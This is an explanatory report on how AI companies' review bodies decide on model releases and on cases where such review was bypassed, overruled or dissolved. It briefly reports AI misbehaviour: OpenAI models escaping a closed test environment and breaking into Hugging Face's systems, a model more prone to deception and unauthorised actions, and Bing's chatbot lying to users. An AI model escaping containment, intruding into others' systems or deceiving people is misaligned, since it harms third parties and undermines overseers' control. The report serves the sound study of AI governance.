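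Legal force does not make the reviewers' judgement sound. Under the Common Rule, IRBs also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. An AI company that copied this model exactly could protect the volunteers in its tests but ignore the people its finished product might harm. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could work like an IRB but cover safety and ethics in general.

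US law does not require AI companies to get an independent body's approval before every release. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would license outside organisations to evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026).

### Advice or a veto

The best argument for advisory bodies is that companies are willing to create them. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers because it would reduce their own power. Meta's experience supports this. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, Carozza praises the company for accepting a level of independent scrutiny that others "have not yet embraced". An advisory committee may be worth having if the realistic alternative is no committee.

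Advisers may also hear more, because an engineer might describe a worrying test result more readily to a colleague than to somebody who can cancel her project. Schuett and colleagues expect internal boards to get information more easily because their members know people across the company. But they warn that employees find it harder to speak openly about risks when safety conflicts with profit, so an internal adviser may learn about a problem and then describe it too gently. A company can depend less on employees volunteering information by requiring teams to hand over their test results.

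Advisory review can also be faster, because an adviser can answer a question the same afternoon without a quorum or a formal file. The Oversight Board's bylaws, which Schuett and colleagues cite, require at least eight weeks' notice before an in-person meeting and, except in an emergency, two days' notice before a remote one. But a binding review can be fast if the company employs enough reviewers and gives them a deadline.

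The argument for binding power is that a company may ignore good advice when it has a strong reason to. It will often accept a useful suggestion on its merits if the change costs nothing, but it may reject a recommendation to delay a profitable launch, which is when an independent reviewer is most valuable. Schuett and colleagues think that boards with legally binding powers would probably be more effective, and that creating one would be a more credible commitment to safety.

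Binding power also has drawbacks. Reviewers can mistakenly reject a useful product, and other teams may check their own work less thoroughly if they think the reviewers will catch every error. Schuett and colleagues add that a board with substantial powers would need its own oversight. A company may also agree to binding decisions only on small matters. Meta, for example, gave up the final say over individual posts but kept it over policies, which affect billions of posts.

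Given these drawbacks, a reasonable compromise for most products is to let managers go against a review's advice but require them to explain why publicly. A veto is easier to justify where a mistake, such as releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download, could cause severe and irreversible harm.

Outside evaluators can be independent without having a veto. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, call on AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees, report directly to the directors, and publish their findings after limited redactions. Their pay could not depend on their conclusions, and they would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. The signatories do not ask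 for evaluators to have the power to stop a release. A company could still launch a product that its evaluators considered dangerous, but it would be much harder to keep their concerns from the public.

The table applies the six questions to Aether, Microsoft's process for its most advanced models, and Meta's Oversight Board.

| Question | Advisory committee: Aether | Release gate: Microsoft's frontier models | Outside board: Meta's Oversight Board |
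|---|---|---|---|
| Is review compulsory? | No published duty to consult it | Yes, for models that the framework covers | No, the Board selects from users' appeals and Meta's referrals |
| Does work stop until approval? | No | Yes, if the risk stays high or critical | No, it usually rules after Meta has acted on a post |
| Who can override, and must they give reasons? | Managers may decline its advice, with no published duty to explain | Nobody has an explicit power to release a high-risk model, but senior officers judge whether the rating should be lower | Meta has promised to follow rulings, and may decline recommendations if it responds publicly |
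| Who appoints, pays and removes members? | Microsoft, which employs them | Microsoft, which employs the officers and their delegates | Meta appoints the trustees and funds the trust, but cannot fire Board members |
| Who can rewrite the rules? | Microsoft | Microsoft | Meta controls its content policies and must agree to changes in the Board's remit |
| Is the result published? | Rarely | Microsoft publishes the framework, without naming the officers who decide | Yes, with reasons and Meta's responses to recommendations |

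## Who can stop a release at Google, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google and IBM, like Microsoft, leave release decisions to their own employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some power to people outside management. A committee of directors from the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a model's release. Anthropic has a separate trust whose trustees can block some risky decisions and choose most of the company's directors. Executives at both companies still make most release decisions and shape most of the rules.

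### Google's reviewers and safety councils

In a 2019 account of its reviews, Google said that senior experts had authority over launches and sent the hardest questions to executives. This is still one of its clearest descriptions of who decides. In one case, reported by Reuters in 2021, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud division to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project in October 2020 because the system could repeat biases about race and gender. Google turned the work down, but it is unclear whether a senior executive could have accepted it anyway.

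Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. In April 2025 its co-chairs were DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a senior director, Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safeguards against the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Both councils consist of employees, unlike the outside council that Google closed soon after announcing it in 2019.

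DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets internal reviewers block the release of the most dangerous models. It defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, its developers must write a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that they have reduced the risk enough. Under the February 2025 version, a "corporate governance body" had to accept the safety case before general release. Google gave the two DeepMind councils and a company-wide Trust & Compliance Council as examples of such bodies, but did not make any one of them responsible for every release.

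Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework that September and described its risk assessments in more detail, including explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added *Tracked Capability Levels* in certain domains. Google sets all these levels, can change them at any time and employs the people who apply them. There is no well-documented case of either DeepMind council stopping a Gemini release.

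### The change to Google's principles in 2025

Google changed its own rules in February 2025, when it removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list had covered weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google promised instead to use appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

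Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. They also wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that supports national security.

The old list prohibited technology whose main purpose was to injure people, though Google said at the time that it would continue other work with armed forces. If a team had proposed software for aiming missiles, a reviewer could have cited the ban on weapons without weighing the project's benefits. Under the new principles, she has to argue that the project lacks appropriate oversight or conflicts with international law, and a colleague who wants the contract can disagree with her on both points. Google made her job harder without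 abolishing any review body or needing an outsider's consent.

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM's AI Ethics Board handles cases from across the company. In a 2023 account of its AI governance, IBM said the global AI ethics leader from IBM Research and the chief privacy and trust officer co-chaired the Board. The other members were senior representatives of different parts of the business.

Each IBM business unit has *focal points*, employees who look for ethical problems in its projects, much as Microsoft's champions do. They handle lower-risk uses and refer harder ones to the Board. Above the Board, a Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders sets the company's strategy on privacy, data and technology ethics. IBM therefore has an escalation route, but in its account it does not say whether the Committee can overrule the Board on a particular product, or whether the Committee would have to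 explain its decision.

IBM's Board has turned down at least one customer. Its co-chair, Christina Montgomery, told Reuters that early in the Covid-19 pandemic a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and masks. The Board declined because manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on people's privacy. As co-chair, Montgomery has an interest in making the Board look effective.

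In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of the US Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose face recognition software. The withdrawal affected far more customers than the pandemic case, but a chief executive's decision to leave a market is weak evidence of the Board's power. A case in which the Board refused a product that Krishna wanted to sell would be more informative.

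### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) examines advanced models before release, under a procedure in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has *High* capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* capability if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

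The review has four main steps.

1. Staff run automated tests of the model and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies or outside experts.
3. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk.
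4. SAG recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes management's final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI adds that SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without it. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but SAG's assessment of whether they are sufficient is advisory.

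The chief executive's office also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who objects to a popular launch might be seeking reappointment from that office within months. SAG also reviews changes to the framework, but these follow the same process, and the same decision-maker has the final say.

It is harder for OpenAI's management to quietly ignore the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) because the company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The board of directors can also reverse management's decision.

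OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the competitor has done so and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

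In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, meant to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can propose changes to the framework. OpenAI's lawyers oversee that process and present important changes to the directors' Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the framework does not explicitly let the Committee reject them.

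### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee and its full board the power to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed, according to The Decoder. Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. OpenAI also has an outside council on well-being, which only advises.

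The SSC's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. California's and Delaware's attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring after obtaining 20 concessions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the plan. The most important concessions for release decisions were as follows.

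- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) specifically excludes shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
- Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's. Fortune (2025) reported that he may attend all the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions.
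- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the for-profit board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI also has to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Google could remove its list of prohibited applications without asking anyone, but OpenAI would risk a dispute with two state governments if it abolished the SSC's power.

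The SSC has used its authority. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more information caused delays at other times, and he said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the SSC acted. OpenAI accepted both formal requests for a delay, so it is unclear what would happen if it refused one.

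The limits of the SSC's power are also unclear. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the for-profit board, including Altman. OpenAI had until late October to appoint another director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the SSC's part-time members had their own staff to help check what management told them.

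The power to stop a release may come too late to prevent an accident during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about these warnings before the attack. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

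### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its trust

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Under the 2025 version, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, checked major contracts against the policy and received reports of violations, which employees could make anonymously. The Officer shared the final decision on deployment with the chief executive.

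The Officer is also part of management. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. He had the expertise and seniority to object to a release, but he also helped run the company that wanted it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it can elect a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. This is an indirect and probably slow way to stop a release. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

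The Trust gained more direct powers in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Trust and the board must both approve when Anthropic's decision to proceed depends partly on *marginal risk*, the risk that Anthropic would add to what other companies are already doing. For example, if a rival's model already helps novices carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would make little difference, and the trustees could reject this argument. OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards cover the same situation but do not specifically require approval from anyone outside management.

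Anthropic expanded the Trust's role again in April 2026. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust also receives regular briefings. These changes make the trustees less dependent on management's account.

### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

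Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced much of the old system. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from the stronger safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals.

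The new system gives outsiders more information but constrains Anthropic less. GovAI explains that, under the policy, the company can report that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still go ahead with a release. It must explain why, and in marginal-risk cases it needs the Trust's approval. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the change.

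A company that pauses while less careful competitors continue may lose customers and influence without making the world safer. This is a reasonable argument against pausing, but it applies to almost any costly safety commitment and becomes more tempting as competition grows. Requiring the trustees' approval is a useful safeguard because they do not profit from the release.

The old thresholds already depended heavily on judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one when launching an earlier model.

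Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, four of them dated February 2026 or later. Some changes followed problems with compliance. In 2024 the company found that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

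Each change may have been sensible, since a deadline that encourages poor tests should be changed and few companies could stop an expert employee from stealing from them. But a company that can revise a requirement shortly before it would apply has promised less than it appears to. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic does publish its revisions and the reasons for them, so outsiders can see when a rule has become weaker.

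### The powers compared

The table covers each body's formal powers. Where a company has not published a rule, an executive may still be able to intervene.

| Body | Formal power | Who can override it | Who can change its rules | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's launch reviewers and DeepMind's councils | Review projects, and approve safety cases for the most dangerous models | Executives decide the hardest cases, with no published override rule | Google | The cloud committee refused a lending project in 2020 |
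| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Reviews cases that business units send it | No published rule | IBM | Declined a face recognition request early in the pandemic |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends whether to deploy a model | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | No public example of a recommendation against release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Unclear, because its contract is unpublished | OpenAI, within its agreements with two attorneys general | Formally requested two delays |
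| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves training and deployment decisions, under the 2025 policy | No published rule for a disagreement with the chief executive | The board, after consulting the Trust, under the 2025 policy | No public example of a refusal |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve decisions that rely on marginal risk, and can elect most directors | Nobody in management, but shareholders can change its powers | Anthropic's board for the policy, and a large majority of shareholders for the Trust itself | No public example of a veto |

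The evidence for OpenAI's committee is the strongest, because Kolter described its interventions under oath and they concerned AI models rather than a single customer's project. The Google and IBM cases are evidence that reviewers turned down business, but both are from 2020 and come from the companies' own ethics staff. The lack of public refusals elsewhere could mean that reviewers never object, that developers fix problems before a formal decision, or that the companies keep disagreements private.

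### Delays in 2026

Executives and safety staff caused several of the most visible delays of 2026, and only some of those delays followed from a rule. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level might, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

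Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider measures. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

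The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to act, because a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards even during development. But the company had not yet specified safeguards for that level. It had promised to update the framework before any of its models reached it, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical without doing so. OpenAI's staff therefore had to design the controls while deciding which work could continue. The framework required some kind of restraint, but management could largely decide how long it lasted and how much work it covered.

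The next delay was less clearly the result of a rule. On 28 September OpenAI said it would hold back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models. SAG or the SSC may have been involved, but Jain's explanation is not evidence that either used a formal power. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

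Anthropic's delay was more clearly a leader's choice. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

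The Responsible Scaling Policy permits such a delay, and since April 2026 it has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause development whenever the company considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. This permission does not oblige the next chief executive to pause, or prevent Amodei from changing his mind if a competitor gets ahead.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. These measures restrict Anthropic's business more than most committee recommendations described here, but they may do little to reduce the wider danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities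 by a median of only two to three days.

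## Cases in which a review body was bypassed, overruled or dissolved

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own delays in 2026, but when a review fails, the public more often learns about it from a resignation letter, a leaked document or court testimony, sometimes years later. Six cases since 2019 are known in some detail, and they have little in common. In one, Microsoft apparently skipped a required approval. In another, Meta's reviewers carried out their review but approved rules that they should have rejected.

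### Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so a dangerous model could reach the public through either company. The two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), they agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in a search engine. Microsoft said the Board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several advanced models, including GPT-4. On paper, this was a stronger check than Aether's advice because review was compulsory and came before release.

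Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, alleged that Microsoft had bypassed the Board. In a *New York Times* article carried by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the Board's approval first. He said that the Board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

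Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand, and Microsoft denied the claim. Frank Shaw, a company spokesman, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the Board had approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the claim as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and warned that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed.

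Later accounts supported him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the *New Yorker* based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Madhyamam adds that Microsoft confirmed after publication that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

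#### Where the accounts conflict

Microsoft's statements about the model are inconsistent. In February 2023 it told Semafor it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That could be true if a separate test of GPT-4 followed in 2022. But in 2024 Shaw ruled out every OpenAI model, which contradicts the confirmation that Madhyamam describes. He may have made an honest mistake about which test used which model, but his denial still made a well-founded complaint look like a rumour for almost two years.

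It is also unclear which body approved GPT-4, and when. Shaw credited a predecessor of the Board, while Microsoft had told the British government that the Board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4. The Board and its predecessor may be the same group under different names. An approval for the launch in early 2023 would not have covered a test on the public several months earlier.

The accounts also differ on who at OpenAI knew about the test. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time, but someone at OpenAI advised against the plan and so must have known about it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Hagey blames Altman for not telling the directors, which assumes he knew. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI,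 said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Fortune (2023) reported that Bing users in India had apparently encountered the misbehaving chatbot months before February 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist published a conversation in which it professed love for him. Microsoft might have argued that a trial in one country was not a release, though the distinction hardly mattered to those users. A release gate that does not mention trials on the public leaves room for this argument.

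#### What followed at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited number of users in February 2023. According to Business Today (2023), OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into the product. The chatbot insulted users and lied to them, and Microsoft restricted its replies, then spent months restoring longer conversations. Microsoft had told Semafor that its tests in India helped shape the new Bing. If the 2022 test was one of them, the company either missed the warning signs or launched despite them.

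An unapproved test in India contributed to a dispute between OpenAI's directors and Altman. In winter 2022 he told them that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Business Today (2025) describes the test as a pivotal moment in the directors' loss of trust. They fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of them left.

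Toner said afterwards that Altman had often given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. He pointed to an independent review that had concluded that Altman was not fired over worries about product safety. That conclusion is compatible with Toner's complaint, since directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe what he tells them, including what he says about safety approvals.

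Another alleged attempt to avoid review came up in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one.

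The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said a board of directors could not accept the conduct in that scenario even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side, and his opinion assumed that Molo's facts were right. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had sued over whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether anyone skipped a review.

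The Deployment Safety Board seems to have had the formal power that most advisory committees lack, but it had no way to make Microsoft wait. Microsoft already had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start a test whether or not the Board had met. The two companies could have prevented this with software that blocked outside users from a new model until both companies had recorded their approval. They could also have required someone to tell OpenAI's directors about any breach, so that McCauley did not have to hear about it by chance.

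### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI Ethics Board of outside experts in 2018. The Board could only advise. In June 2019 it recommended against face matching on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use. Axon agreed and said it would not sell face matching for its cameras "at this time". This was a clear success for an advisory body, since Axon publicly accepted a limit on its main business.

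In spring 2022, in its second major piece of advice, the Board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would fly drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. This plan went much further than the trial the Board had rejected. Members had urged Axon not to announce it, and nine of them resigned in June.

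Axon paused the project just before the resigning Board members published their letter. Smith said that he had meant to start a public discussion and that a finished product was a long way off. He regretted that members had left before the company could answer their technical questions. The Board's vote did not prevent the announcement, but the threat of resignations and the public criticism seem to have led Axon to pause the project. However, advisers can use that threat only once, and Axon lost most of its experienced critics when they resigned.

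Face matching returned in December 2025, when the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The same kind of search created a serious risk of wrongful arrests in Microsoft's traffic-stop case. The Edmonton trial was more cautious than live use because officers on patrol did not receive alerts and staff checked possible matches later. Smith called it early-stage field research, not a product launch, and said the technology had become more accurate since 2019. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the Ethics Board, objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

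Axon's 2019 promise covered only sales, and only "at this time", so the company did not break it. Advice that depends on a technology's accuracy should also change when the accuracy improves. But Axon and its Board never set an acceptable error rate or agreed who would decide when the technology was ready. By 2025 most of the people who had given the advice had left, so the company could make that decision without them.

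### Google's outside council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to discuss issues such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council had no power over products, and Google closed it on 4 April, before its first meeting.

The dispute over Google's external AI advisory council was about its membership. Google had appointed Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some also objected to the appointment of the head of a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days.

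Google said that the council could not function as it had wanted "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Its internal reviewers kept working, so no product lost an existing check. Still, Google had chosen every member and had no accepted procedure for handling an objection to one of them. When the argument became embarrassing, it could end the council with a short statement. The rules on appointment and removal that Schuett and colleagues recommend would have given the other members a say in how to handle the dispute, though they would not have made James less controversial.

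### Microsoft's Ethics & Society team

Microsoft's Ethics & Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products, but it had no veto. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven, and cut the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs. Platformer reported the closure that month.

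One of the team's last known pieces of advice was a memo warning that Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written requests, could harm artists by imitating their style. Microsoft staff proposed blocking requests that named living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that the company adopted neither idea before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft chose other safeguards.

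Platformer also obtained a recording of the October meeting about the reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably would not, because the pressures remained the same. He denied that the work was disappearing and said Microsoft was moving it into the product teams.

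Microsoft gave much the same answer when the closure became public, saying that the Office of Responsible AI and Aether remained and that it had been increasing its responsible AI staff. The answer had substance, because the Office wrote the rules and ran the reviews of Sensitive Uses, neither of which had been the closed team's job. But the Office did not replace people who could work with designers before a design was fixed. Former members who moved into product groups could still do this, though they now answered to managers with launch dates to meet.

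OpenAI has also closed teams of this kind. Rosie Campbell, a former member of its AGI Readiness team, testified in the Musk trial that the company dissolved the team at the end of 2024. The Mendocino Voice reported that members could apply for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none in which she could continue the work she cared about, and left. Letting members transfer does not preserve a team's work unless someone assigns that work to those who stay.

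### Meta's rules for chatbots

The people who reviewed Meta's chatbot rules had formal authority and approved them. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages. It defined which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

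The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let chatbots write passages that demeaned people because of their race, and write false claims about real people if the text carried a disclaimer. The standards marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate and, according to the document, did not necessarily describe ideal replies.

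Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation the next day. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

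Stone's explanation is hard to accept as it stands. If the examples contradicted company policy, at least three departments and the chief ethicist approved the document without noticing. That can happen, particularly when each department reads 200 pages for its own concerns. A lawyer may check whether a reply is legal, and an engineer may check whether contractors can apply the rule consistently. Or the reviewers may have noticed the examples and thought them tolerable. Meta has not published the reviewers' comments, which would settle which of these happened.

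Either way, the review procedure worked, and nobody bypassed or overruled the reviewers. A chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old would have complied with the standard, so later checks against it would have passed the conversation. A stronger release gate would not have helped, because it would have applied the same standard. Somebody needed to examine the standard from the position of the people it affected. A child psychologist, or a parent without a stake in the product, could have read it in an afternoon and would probably have objected to the passage on romance.

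### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its members study subjects such as mental health and the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI said that it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council could only advise. On the same day, Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December.

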